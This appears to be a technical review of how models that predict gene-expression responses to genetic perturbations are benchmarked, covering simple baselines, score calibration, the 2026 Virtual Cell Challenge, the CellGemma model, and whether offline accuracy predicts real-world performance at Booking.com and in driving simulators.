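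Two such models, Geneformer and TranscriptFormer, ranked below the training mean overall. The ten best sets of vectors all came from prior knowledge, such as maps of which proteins interact or written descriptions of what each gene does. In K562 cells, the best set closed 77% of the gap between the training mean's error and the estimated experimental error.

Pretraining on unperturbed cells can improve predictions about interventions, though using biologists' written knowledge of the genes helps more. Some of that knowledge comes from earlier experiments, so its benefit is partly due to interventional data. All these methods also trained on many perturbations in the same cell line, so the results show what observational data add to experiments, not how well they work alone.

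### Why an average scores well

Suppose that silencing almost any gene in a panel stresses the cell in the same way. Measured on four other genes, the average change from the controls is (2, 2, −2, −2). Silencing gene A gives (3, 1, −2, −2). If a model predicts the average for every gene, its prediction for A has a correlation of 0.94 with the true response, although it contains no information about A in particular. The table compares this prediction with three others:

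| Prediction for gene A | Correlation of changes from control | Squared error (summed) | Correlation after subtracting the shared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared response (2, 2, −2, −2) | 0.94 | 2 | Undefined |
| Halfway to the truth (2.5, 1.5, −2, −2) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right difference, three times too large (5, −1, −2, −2) | 0.89 | 8 | 1 |
| Opposite difference (1, 3, −2, −2) | 0.78 | 8 | −1 |

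The third prediction correctly describes how A differs from other genes but exaggerates the difference, so it scores worse than the shared response on both ordinary measures. The last prediction reverses the difference and still gets a correlation of 0.78.

Wong and colleagues found that, across three real datasets, the training mean's correlation was 0.07 higher than that of GEARS and 0.10 higher than that of scGPT. There was no significant difference when they used only the 20 genes that changed most. They then improved the mean by using the fact that silencing a gene lowers its own activity. Their "CRISPR-informed mean" sets a silenced gene to zero, doubles an activated gene's average, and leaves all other genes at their averages. It outperformed the deep models. The perturbed gene is often among the 20 that change most, and a blog post by ekernf01, *We predict that the transcript abundance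 from the gene we are knocking down will (checks notes) decrease*, cites work in which leaving that gene out could reverse a benchmark's conclusion.

Squared error also favors the average because silencing a gene meaningfully changes only a tiny fraction of genes. *Needles in the Haystack* (2026) notes that an average is therefore right for the vast majority of genes and wrong for the ones that matter. Suppose that silencing a gene changes 10 of 1,000 genes by one unit each, beyond the shared response. Predicting the shared response gives a mean squared error of 0.01. A model that is right on average about all 1,000 genes, but with a random error of 0.2 in each, gets 0.04, which is four times as high even though the model has learned something about the effect of silencing this gene. *Bias-variance analysis*, a supplement to a 2025 benchmark, makes the general point that a model with no perturbation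 effect at all can have a lower squared error than the true model.

The controls can also inflate correlations. Benchmarks usually subtract the same control average from the prediction and from the measured response, so if a gene looks too active in the controls by chance, its activity will seem to have fallen in both. Nicol, Shivakumar and Irizarry (2026) showed in *Spurious correlation inflates performance in single-cell perturbation prediction* that this systematically raises correlation scores. Suppose that no perturbation has any effect, the noise is alike in every gene, and the training mean averages over very many perturbations. If there are ten times as many control cells as cells per perturbation, the training mean will have a correlation of about 0.30 with the measured responses. If the numbers are equal, the correlation will be about 0.71.

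### Subtracting the shared response

In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the shared response in ten Perturb-seq datasets. For each silenced or activated gene, they calculated the cosine similarity between the response to that change and the average response, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.76 in the Adamson data, 0.50 in Norman's and 0.32 in Replogle's K562 data.

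This comes partly from the choice of genes. Adamson and Norman each chose genes involved in particular processes, so similar responses were likely. The cells' biology also contributes. In the RPE1 data, 46% of perturbed cells were in G1, the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of controls. Many of the perturbations destabilize chromosomes, and RPE1 cells tend to stop dividing when that happens, whichever gene was responsible.

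The team then tested CPA, GEARS and scGPT on genes absent from training. The training mean beat all three in every dataset on the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual changes from control. The models' scores closely tracked the size of the shared response, with correlations across the ten datasets of 0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT, so a high score mostly meant that the dataset was easy.

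Systema corrects for this by measuring changes from the average of the perturbed cells instead of from the controls, as in the last column of the table above. With this reference, every method scored low on new single genes, with scGPT only slightly above the rest. The correlation between the scores and the size of the shared response also fell to 0.21. For Norman's pairs with at least one gene in the training data, GEARS and scGPT scored highest, along with a simple average of the two single responses. When both genes were new, only GEARS and scGPT had correlations that weren't negative.

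A second score, centroid accuracy, measures whether a prediction is closer to the measured effect of perturbing the correct gene than to the effects of perturbing other genes. The models again barely exceeded the training mean, but scGPT did noticeably better for some groups of genes, such as those that code for parts of the ribosome. Its predictions could also help distinguish perturbations that destabilize chromosomes from those that don't, with an AUROC of 0.73. Viñas Torné and colleagues suggest that scGPT's pretraining may have helped here, which is plausible because genes that work together tend to vary together in unperturbed cells. But they did not compare scGPT with a version that had no pretraining.

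Subtracting the shared response isn't always right. If a lab wants to know whether silencing a gene will stop cells from dividing, a response common to many genes is part of the answer. The lab should subtract that response only to find out how one gene differs from the rest, for example when choosing a drug target from a list of 2,000. The corrected correlation also ignores the strength of the response, so the exaggerated prediction in the table gets a perfect 1.

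Another problem, which Palla raises in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, is that the new reference depends on the dataset. If the average includes the held-out genes, information about the test results leaks into the score. If it includes only the training genes, the score depends on the split, so results from different splits aren't strictly comparable.

### Positive and negative controls for scores

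Other researchers responded that the scores were at fault, and that researchers should test a benchmark's scores before using them to evaluate models. In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) proposed giving each score a negative control, which should do badly, and a positive control, which should do well. The training mean serves as the negative control. For the positive control, they randomly split the cells with the same perturbation in half and used the average of one half to predict the other. This "technical duplicate" shows how well one could predict the result by repeating the experiment.

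The duplicate is itself noisy, which matters for squared error. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, mixed the average response in K562 cells with an independent measurement of the correct response. Squared error was lowest when the measurement had a weight of only 0.2. Under simple assumptions, the best weight is

S / (S + V)

where S is the squared size of the part of the response that is specific to the perturbation, and V is the variance of the measurement noise. A weight of 0.2 would mean that the noise was four times as large as the signal, in which case a real repeat of the experiment would have a larger squared error than the average. Correlation and the recovery of the 20 most affected genes, by contrast, kept improving as the weight on the measurement rose.

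Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) give a fuller version of the reply in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. The paper adds a positive control called the "interpolated duplicate", which blends the duplicate with an average prediction to reduce noise. It also introduces the dynamic range fraction, a measure of how well a score separates the positive control from the negative one. For example, if the average gets 0.60 on some score and the duplicate gets 0.62, that score can barely distinguish a model that has learned something from one that hasn't.

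Miller and colleagues checked 13 scores on 14 datasets. Plain squared error and the correlation of changes from control often separated the controls poorly, while rank-based scores and scores that give more weight to affected genes consistently separated them. On these better-calibrated scores, deep models beat the training mean, the no-change prediction and linear models, and in some cases the additive reference for pairs.

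*Diversity by Design* uses a weighted error in which a gene's weight for each perturbation depends on how clearly its activity differs from its activity under all the other perturbations. In the example with 1,000 genes, putting all the weight on the 10 affected genes would give the shared response an error of 1 and the noisy but informative model an error of 0.04, which reverses their order. When Mejia and colleagues trained GEARS to minimize the weighted error instead of the plain one, its predictions improved and varied more between perturbations. Training with plain squared error can therefore lead a model to predict the average, and evaluating with it can then give that model a good score.

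The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues showed that seven models were no more accurate than simple arithmetic on four widely used datasets. Diluted signals can't fully explain this, because in their test on pairs, the additive reference was also more accurate on the genes that changed most. Miller and colleagues showed that deep models' predictions still contain some information about individual perturbations, which the usual scores can hide. Shift Bioscience, the company whose researchers led the reply, goes much further and says the results suggest such models can be effective for finding drug targets. Establishing that would require showing that a lab picks better targets with these models than with a simple method such as Cole and colleagues' nearest neighbors.

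The reply also doesn't show that pretraining on unperturbed cells was what helped. GEARS, for instance, has no such pretraining and instead uses the Gene Ontology, a database of known gene functions.

The claim that deep learning does not outperform simple references is no longer true of every model. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026), which reviews the evidence up to August 2026, describes TxPert, a newer model that beats the additive reference on both new single genes and new pairs. TxPert too uses maps of known relationships between genes.

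### Scores that ignore which genes changed

A score that separates good predictions from bad ones in some respects can still miss an obvious error. Some benchmarks compare the distribution of predicted changes with the distribution of measured changes, without matching them gene by gene. If the true response to perturbing gene A is (3, 1, −2, −2) across four genes, the prediction (−2, −2, 3, 1) gets the direction of every change wrong. But the distance between the two distributions is zero because they contain the same four numbers.

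Huang and colleagues turned this into a test for scores. They took a good estimate of each response, shuffled its values among the genes, and checked whether the score changed. Five scores that match predictions to genes, including correlation and squared error, all changed. Two popular distances between distributions, the energy distance and the Wasserstein distance, did not change at all. (This applies to distances calculated on the values across genes. Distances between whole cells, which keep each gene in its place, can behave differently.)

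They also reported every model's score as a gain over the training mean from the same split. Their main score was the share of the 100 most strongly affected genes whose direction of change the model predicted correctly. In RPE1 cells, a fairly simple regression on protein sequences beat the training mean by 2.31 percentage points (95% interval 1.45 to 3.18), or about two more correct genes out of 100. The gain was small but appeared in all six splits. The regression showed no detectable gain in K562, and in Norman's data the interval included zero.

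The RPE1 gain rose with the number of perturbations in the training set, from 0.01 points with a tenth of the training genes to 1.33 with a quarter and 2.38 with all 871. Huang and colleagues argue that the gain depends on whether the training set includes genes similar to the one in question, rather than on the number of genes. That makes sense, but adding genes at random also makes it more likely that a similar gene is included, so this experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

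Evaluation software can also introduce errors. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, examined scores that compare the genes a model predicts will change significantly with the genes that did. Many models output only one average profile per perturbation. A common evaluation program copies this profile once for each measured cell and runs a significance test as if the copies were independent cells. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, the copying multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6, so a value of 0.5, which is far from significant, becomes 3.8.

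As a result, 67% of the 621 million perturbation-gene combinations tested passed as significant. Even for the no-change prediction, which contains no information about any perturbation, 69% of genes passed. The fault particularly affected precision, the share of a model's predicted genes that are on the measured list. When the researchers raised the maximum list length from 50 genes to 4,000, the model with the best precision changed in 87% of comparisons.

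With lists of 50 to 200 genes, where the fault does less damage, they compared eight methods on six datasets. These are six of them:

| Method | Squared error | Correlation of changes from control | Overlap with the most affected genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with Gene Ontology features | 0.127 | 0.55 | 7.2% |
| Random forest with scFoundation features | 0.118 | 0.52 | 7.1% |
| Training mean | 0.124 | 0.49 | 6.7% |
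| Linear model from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | 0.143 | 0.48 | 6.1% |
| Linear (ridge) regression with scFoundation features | 0.123 | 0.46 | 6.4% |
| GEARS | 0.165 | 0.45 | 6.3% |

The features that scFoundation learned from unperturbed cells helped a random forest but mostly did not help a linear regression, which scored below the training mean on two of the three scores. Testing pretrained features with only one type of predictor can therefore understate their value. All the methods ran with default settings, and tuning might change their order. In the last column, picking genes at random would give an overlap of about 1%, and the training mean gives 6.7%. The best method, which uses information about the individual gene, scores only half a percentage point higher than the training mean.

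### What to report together

A benchmark needs several references because each one tests for something different. Stańczak and Niazi recommend the additive reference for pairs, the training mean or a prediction of no change where effects are small, and a regularized linear regression to check whether a more complicated model adds anything. Sun, Zhu and Chen (*Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, 2026) use a majority vote when the task is only to predict whether a gene goes up or down. The vote predicts the direction each gene usually took in the training data. A study that credits pretraining on unperturbed cells for a model's accuracy also needs to test the same network trained from random weights, as Wong and colleagues did for scGPT. A technical duplicate shows how much a model could still improve.

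The scores also need to cover for one another. The table draws partly on a comparison by Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*:

| Score | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error over a fixed set of genes | Size of the errors | Real effects, when most genes don't change |
| Error weighted towards affected genes | Accuracy where this perturbation matters | False alarms in the other genes |
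| Correlation after subtracting the training mean | How this perturbation differs from the rest | Strength of the response |
| Rank of the correct perturbation among all of them | Whether predictions tell perturbations apart | Size of the errors; also depends on how alike the perturbations are |
| Recovery of interactions | Departures from the sum of single effects | Everything else, and it needs data on pairs |

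*PerturBench* recommends reporting squared error and rank together, because a model that predicts nearly the same response for every gene can have a low squared error even though its rank will be close to chance.

For all of these scores, an evaluator should leave the perturbed gene out of the calculation, and use one half of the control cells for the predictions and the other half for the measured responses, so that the two don't share noise. Margins of error should be based on the variation between perturbations, because thousands of cells with the same perturbed gene provide only one test of whether a model can predict the effects of perturbing a new gene.

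Results for individual perturbations are more informative than one average. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) measured how much of the achievable accuracy a simple reference prediction already reaches for each perturbation in nine datasets. In about 40% of the evaluations, the reference was so accurate that even a perfect model could hardly have improved on it. Averaging those cases with the rest understates a good model's advantage over a simple one.

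## Predicting responses in cell types that were never perturbed

When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested predictions for newly silenced genes, one linear model had an unfair advantage because it used the results of silencing the same genes in another cell line. A lab that needs a prediction has good reason to use such results, because some cells are very hard to experiment on. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), which announces a prediction contest, cites rare cell types, cells that do not multiply outside the body, and diseased cells that labs cannot culture faithfully. Biologists can often measure gene activity in unperturbed samples of such cells, but they have perturbation results only for other cells.

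The task is then to predict how the new cells would respond, given only their unperturbed state and experiments on other cells. This tests whether observational data about a new setting are enough to adapt experimental results from other settings. It requires less information from observational data than estimating an effect from records alone, because researchers have already silenced the gene in other cells and measured the response.

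### What the transfer assumes

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) calls this problem transportability. The analyst marks on a causal diagram which mechanisms may differ between two populations. The do-calculus helps establish whether experiments in the first population and observational data from the second together determine the effect in the second. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a complete procedure for deciding this.

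Suppose the imaginary hospital's trial found that the drug lowers the risk of death by 10 points in severe patients and 5 points in mild ones. A second hospital has never used the drug, but its records show that 20% of its patients are severe. If the drug works equally well in both hospitals for patients of the same severity, then

effect at the second hospital = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (−5) = −6 points

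The two effects came from the trial, and only the mix of patients came from the second hospital's records. If many patients there also take another medicine that blocks the drug, the formula is wrong, and data on severity can't reveal the error.

With cells, the unperturbed state takes the place of severity. A model learns a function r(g, s), the response to silencing gene g in cells whose unperturbed state is s, and applies it to the state of the new cells. This works only if r is the same function in every cell type, so the measured state must include anything that makes cell types respond differently. The new state must also be close enough to the states in the training data, which is the overlap condition again.

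Two cell lines can have the same gene activity when unperturbed and still respond differently to the same perturbation. Suppose gene A keeps gene B active in both lines, while a backup gene, C, stays silent as long as A works. In the first line, C can take over if A is lost. In the second, the DNA around C is packed too tightly for the cell to switch it on. Silencing A therefore leaves B active in the first line but shuts it down in the second. Measuring how tightly the DNA is packed could tell the two lines apart.

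The amount of training data can also be misleading, because a screen of a million cells from one line provides many examples of the silenced gene g but little more than one example of the unperturbed state s. Cells in a line vary, for instance in how close they are to dividing, but much less than cells from different tissues. To learn how responses depend on s, a model needs data from silencing the same gene in many kinds of cell.

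### The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge

Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, ran the largest test of this kind in 2026. Its researchers silenced genes in six cell lines from different tissues. They used three lines for a public leaderboard, which opened in August, and kept the other three for the final test. For each line, entrants received the gene activity of unperturbed cells and a list of genes to silence. They could train on any other data, but they received no perturbation results from the six lines.

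The final test covered 300 knockdowns in three cell lines, but few of the target genes were new. According to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese press report that draws on Arc's analysis, 277 of the 300 appeared in public screens of K562 cells, and 298 in data on two other lines, HCT116 and HEK293T. The challenge therefore tested almost only whether models could transfer known responses to new cells.

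Arc combined six metrics into the final score, because the first challenge had shown that a narrower score invites teams to optimize for the score instead of the biology. These were the three leading entries:

| Team | Final score | Perturbation data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioInsight AI Lab (Illumina) | 0.440 | Mainly its own atlas of more than 200 disease-related cell lines | Meta-analysis that gives more weight to the more informative experiments |
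| FlowState (two independent researchers) | 0.335 | 222 public datasets covering 86 cell contexts | Separate steps for the direction, the size and the cell-to-cell variation of the response |
| X-team (Xaira Therapeutics) | 0.326 | Its own and outside screens, more than 37 million cells | Output of a foundation model combined with measured knockdowns, then corrected statistically |

The top five teams all started from measured responses to the same knockdowns in other cells and adjusted them to the new line. One of the five was X-team, from Xaira Therapeutics, whose model *X-Cell* is among the largest in the field. X-Cell is a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct data from corrupted versions, and its developers say it generalizes to unseen cell types without further training. In the competition, X-team did not rely on X-Cell's predictions alone.

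The teams in second to seventh place scored within 0.020 of each other, so their order means little. Entrants had to submit individual cells, and Arc found that generating those cells differently from the same predicted averages could change a score by 0.004, which is more than the gap of about 0.002 between third and fourth place. Illumina's lead of 0.105 is much too large for this to explain.

Illumina's win could be due to its data or its method. Illumina (2026) credited the atlas in the headline of its announcement, and the scientist in charge of the atlas pointed to the depth, diversity and quality of the data. That is plausible given the number of cell lines, but FlowState differed from Illumina in both method and data. Running FlowState's method on Illumina's atlas, or Illumina's method on the public datasets, would separate the effects of data and method. FlowState came second and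 another team that used only public experiments came sixth, which shows that a team can rank highly without private data.

The 2025 challenge was easier in one respect. Entrants had to predict responses in a single line of embryonic stem cells, and they received some perturbation results from that line first, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. Almost every model did worse than the reference on one of the three metrics, average absolute error. The leaderboard did not penalize this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two. Arc concluded that models were not yet consistently beating naive references. The third-place team combined measured responses from several other cell lines, giving more weight to similar ones, much as the leaders did a year later.

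### Predictions that were too alike

After the 2026 challenge, Arc examined the ten best models on the validation lines by comparing responses to the same knockdown in different cell lines. The measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, while the models' predictions had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. Arc concluded that the models had learned what cell types have in common but were poor at predicting what is particular to each.

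It is easy to score fairly well by copying responses from other cell lines, without using any information about the target cells. Suppose the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, and 55% of the variance in each line's response is shared by all lines, while the rest is unrelated between lines. Copying the response from one other line would give a correlation of 0.55. Averaging ten other lines would give 0.71, and averaging a very large number would give 0.74. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said at the award ceremony that current models did not yet add much to a direct measurement from another cell line.

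Part of the gap between 0.55 and 0.77 would exist even if the model predicted as well as its information allowed. A model that cannot tell how a new cell line will differ from the others should predict the response they share, which makes its predictions more alike than the real responses. Adding arbitrary differences between cell lines to the predictions would lower their similarity to 0.55 but make them less accurate. Measurement noise also makes real responses look less alike than they are. If repeating an experiment in the same cells gave a correlation of 0.8, a true similarity of 0.69 between cell lines would appear as 0.55.

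The models also predicted too many changed genes. In the real experiments, a knockdown typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly, but on the validation lines Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500 and X-team's about 122 to 136. Even if Illumina's 500 included all 44, more than 90% of them would be false alarms. This may be partly because the simulated cells vary too little, which makes too many genes test as significant, as Panagopoulos and colleagues found with copied profiles. The winning entry could therefore be useful for ranking genes, but a biologist should not rely on its list of changed genes.

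Scores were clearly lower in U-87MG, a brain-tumor line, than in the other two final lines. Knockdowns changed a median of 102 genes in U-87MG, compared with 25 and 32 in the others. This broader response may explain the lower scores, since it is hard to predict from cells that respond less, but with only three lines the link could be a coincidence.

Across the 638 teams with scores in both phases, validation scores predicted final scores well. The ranking was much less stable among the top 20 teams on the validation leaderboard, where FlowState rose from fifth to second and X-team fell from second to third. Three cell lines are enough to tell a good model from a bad one but too few to choose between two good ones, because chance matters more when models are close in quality. Suppose the quality of all entries has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the choice of cell lines adds independent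 noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each score. Validation and final scores would then have a correlation of 0.96. Among leading teams whose quality has a standard deviation of only 0.01, the correlation would be 0.20.

### CellGemma

*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, December 1, 2026) describes a language model that treats genes as words and predicts how gene expression responds to many kinds of intervention. The researchers, at Google and the University of Pennsylvania, trained it on more than 564 million single-cell profiles. They then fine-tuned it on ten datasets with 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines, and also supplied known relationships between genes as text.

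CellGemma predicts only how a response deviates from the population average. If the average change in four genes is (2, 2, −2, −2) and the true response is (3, 1, −2, −2), the training target is (1, −1, 0, 0). The model therefore cannot reach a low training error just by reproducing the average response.

The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured changes in gene activity, as a percentage of the highest correlation possible given measurement noise. Across 32 held-out settings, CellGemma scored 49%, compared with 33% for the population mean and 31% for the best published model of similar breadth, making it the only broad model to beat the mean.

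Most of the 32 settings do not test transfer to new cells, however. All the knockdown tests hold out genes, in cell lines that the training data include, so they test something different from the 2026 challenge. Five datasets on drugs and cytokines (proteins that cells use as signals) do hold out whole cell lines or cell types, and each has a matching test with new drugs or cytokines. These are the correlations, before any adjustment for noise:

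| Dataset | CellGemma, new cells | Mean, new cells | CellGemma, new perturbations | Mean, new perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe (drugs) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| E.Bay (drugs) | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| L1000 (drugs) | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Parse (cytokines) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Dong (cytokines) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

CellGemma beats the mean in every row, by an average of 0.09 for new cells and 0.18 for new perturbations. In two of the five datasets, its lead in new cells is only 0.02 or 0.03. This fits Arc's diagnosis. The mean does better when only the cells are new, probably because a drug's effects in other cells are a good guide to its effects in new ones.

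The researchers also used CellGemma to choose laboratory experiments. CAR T cells are immune cells engineered to kill any cell with a particular protein on its surface. One target is GPNMB, which some thyroid cancers carry in small amounts or not at all. The researchers simulated silencing every gene and applying 15,000 compounds to find ways to increase GPNMB. They tested some of the model's predictions in the lab, all of them for perturbations absent from its training and evaluation data. Some compounds raised GPNMB on the surface of the cancer cells and helped CAR T cells kill them.

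These results are better evidence than another benchmark score because nobody could have tuned the model to them. But the effects varied between thyroid cancer lines, so success in one line did not guarantee success in another. The strength of the evidence for the model also depends on how often compounds chosen by a simpler method would have worked.

### What the unperturbed cells contributed

The results don't show how much of CellGemma's 16-point lead over the population mean comes from observational data and how much from interventional data. The 564 million profiles, the perturbation datasets, the text about genes and the decision to model deviations all contributed to the lead. To see what the first stage of training added, the researchers would also need to train a version that starts from random weights, as Wong and colleagues did with scGPT.

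State, the model that Arc released in 2025, has separate parts for observational and perturbation data. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026), one part learned to represent cells from 167 million observational profiles, and the other used more than 100 million perturbed cells from 70 cell lines to learn how perturbations shift that representation. A good score for the whole model doesn't show how much the first part contributed. Measuring that requires an experiment that changes only the observational data.

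In *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained six models on perturbation data from two studies of K562 cells and tested them on a third. When they pooled the data without adjustment, the models predicted the direction of a gene's change correctly 57.4% of the time. When they first used each study's control cells to put gene activity on a common scale, accuracy rose to between 61.4% and 63.0%, depending on the method. The perturbation experiments were the same in both cases, so the gain of 4 to 6 points came entirely from using the control cells. But every study used K562, so the gain came from correcting for differences between studies, and the result doesn't show whether control cells help with differences between cell types. FlowState put a lot of work into the same kind of correction before the challenge.

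Unperturbed data can also show where a transfer is likely to fail. Mao and colleagues held out cancer cell lines either at random or because their unperturbed state was unlike that of the training lines. On average, nine models recovered 21% fewer of the 50 most affected genes in the dissimilar lines than in the randomly chosen ones. The correlation between predicted and measured changes fell by only 3%, and squared error improved slightly, so those two scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

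Xaira's preprint *X-Cell* reports that the largest version of its model generalized to two unseen cell types and beat all the baselines after "self-supervised test-time adaptation", which is additional training on the new data that needs no measured responses as targets. If the model beat them only after this step, some of its advantage came from observational data about the new cells. How much is unclear, and Xaira also combined the model with measured knockdowns, which suggests that the observational data was not enough by itself.

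The most direct check is to give a trained model the wrong unperturbed data. *Beyond the Transcriptome* (2026) did this with ChromaPert, a model that uses measurements of how tightly each cell's DNA is packed, the kind of information that would have revealed the blocked backup gene. The study shuffled these measurements among cells without retraining the model. For all 18 silenced genes in the test, ChromaPert predicted how responses depended on a cell's state better with the correct measurements, so it was using real information about the cells. But the drop in accuracy after shuffling may overstate the value of that information, because a model trained without it might have learned to make up for its absence.

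The contribution of perturbation data from other cells is easier to measure. In *PerturbMap*, Cui, Liu and Sun (2026) studied melanoma cells in three conditions: alone, with the immune signal interferon gamma, and with immune cells. Their base model predicted the response to a perturbation in one condition from the responses to other perturbations in that condition and data on unperturbed cells. The correct measured response was among the ten closest to the model's prediction 74.5% of the time, which rose to 80.5% when they added the measured responses to the same perturbation from the other two conditions. Copying those responses unchanged gave a larger squared error than adjusting them.

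That six-point gain was for one kind of cell in different surroundings, where the target condition already had its own perturbation data. When the target has none, responses measured elsewhere probably help much more, because the alternative is to predict from unperturbed cells alone.

Features learned from unperturbed cells can be misleading in a new cell line. In *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?*, Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026) trained a model on Geneformer's representations of perturbed cells from the 2025 challenge to estimate how strongly each knockdown had affected its target gene. This is easier than predicting a response, since the model sees the cells after the perturbation. On new genes in the same cell line, the model explained 15% of the variance, while random features explained none. When they applied it unchanged to two other cell lines, the correlation between its ranking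 and the correct one was −0.14 in RPE1 and −0.27 in K562. The held-out score from the first cell line did not predict this failure, though differences in how the labs processed the data may have contributed to it.

For the 2026 challenge entries, it remains unknown how much of the accuracy comes from unperturbed cells of the target line and how much from experiments on other cells. A team could estimate this by rerunning its model with unperturbed cells from a line other than the one being predicted. If the score hardly fell, almost all of the model's accuracy would be coming from the experiments on other cells.

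## Scoring the same models on observational and interventional data

The most direct way to test whether observational accuracy predicts interventional accuracy is to score a set of models on both and correlate the scores, as Neal and colleagues did for models that estimate treatment effects. The test requires at least one experiment and many models, each scored on both kinds of data. The models in Li and colleagues' intensive-care study were not scored on both.

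### How many models it takes

A correlation based on a few models can be far off by chance. To calculate the margin of error, statisticians convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models, and then convert the ends of the interval back to correlations. These are some 90% intervals:

| Number of models | If the observed correlation is 0 | If it is 0.7 |
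|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.55 to 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.90 |
| 23 | −0.35 to 0.35 | 0.46 to 0.84 |
| 82 | −0.18 to 0.18 | 0.59 to 0.78 |
| 272 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

With 23 models and a correlation near zero, an evaluator can rule out a strong link between observational and interventional scores but not a moderate one. This conclusion assumes that the models are independent. Ten versions of one network saved at different points in training provide much less information than ten networks from different teams.

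Even a precise correlation can mislead if the set mixes very poor models with good ones, as with the entries in the Virtual Cell Challenge. Suppose ten of 20 models are broken. The broken models score about 50% on both tests and the working ones about 90%, and within each group the two scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation across all 20 is about 0.98, but among the ten working models it is zero. The working model with the best observational score would have, on average, about 4.6 points lower interventional accuracy than the best of the ten. A study should report this gap along with the correlation, and calculate both for models that somebody might use.

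Noise in the scores makes the correlation between observational and interventional accuracy look weaker than it is. If half the variance in the interventional scores is due to chance, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.35. Small experiments can therefore miss a useful correlation, especially when the models are of similar quality.

### Offline gains and bookings at Booking.com

The best-known comparison from industry is *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), by Bernardi and two colleagues at the travel site Booking.com. They measured how much new models improved on the ones already in use, both on past data (the offline gain) and on a business measure, such as the share of visitors who book, in a randomized trial of the two models (the online gain). Across 23 classifiers and rankers, the correlation between these gains was −0.1, according to Data Science Central's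 *Surprise*. By the formula above, the 90% interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.26.

That is good evidence against a strong link at Booking.com, but it isn't quite a test of interventional accuracy. The models predicted things like whether a visitor was planning a family trip, while the trials measured whether acting on these predictions led to more bookings. Better predictions don't necessarily increase bookings. Bernardi and colleagues describe a model that learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was looking at. Visitors clicked on them, as the model predicted, but then had too many similar hotels to choose from and booked less.

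Other explanations cast less doubt on the offline score. After years of improvements, there may be little left to gain from a better model. Two good models also agree about most visitors, so they can produce different results for only a few people in a trial. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a current model that is right 80% of the time. If a new model corrects half of its errors and makes new ones in 5% of cases, accuracy rises to 85%, but the two models disagree about only 15% of visitors. A more accurate model could also lose its advantage by taking longer to run. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its pages by about 30%, it lost about 0.5% of conversions (visits that end in a booking).

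Chance may also explain some of the result. In a trial with 100,000 visitors per arm, of whom 5% book, the standard error of the relative gain is about 2%, four times the 0.5% loss that Booking.com considered relevant. Larger trials would have less noise, but the gains of a mature system may also be small.

*Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019) charts a standard offline ranking score and online bookings, which both improve over a series of models. The charts include only models that Airbnb deployed, and its engineers say that failed attempts outnumbered successful ones. If a company drops every model that improves offline but fails online, both measures will rise together across the remaining models, whether or not the offline score predicts bookings.

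### Steering errors and crashes

Researchers often train self-driving models to imitate an expert driver, then measure how closely the models' steering matches the expert's on recorded trips. Letting a model drive is an intervention, because its steering replaces the expert's and affects what the car encounters next.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested the link between offline scores and driving performance using 45 models in a driving simulator. They varied the training data, the network and the training method, and scored each model at several points in its training. They discarded the half with the worst offline scores, which keeps models that nobody would use from inflating the correlation. In a town and weather absent from training, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had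 a magnitude of only 0.39.

In that town, two of the models had the same mean squared error, 0.0066, but one completed 14 of 25 trips and the other completed just one trip. The researchers compared models by varying one feature at a time, and the model with the lowest squared error was also the best driver in six of 12 comparisons.

Average error does not reflect when the errors happen. If a car traveling at 10 meters per second points 1 degree too far left for 5 seconds, it drifts sideways by almost 0.9 meters. If it alternates between 1 degree left and 1 degree right, it stays roughly in its lane, though the squared error is the same. A single large mistake at a turn can also cause a crash while hardly changing the average. Codevilla and colleagues tried adding up errors over successive moments, but to their surprise this did not raise the correlation. Counting only errors that were large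 relative to the expert's steering raised it to 0.64, and this measure identified the best driver in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

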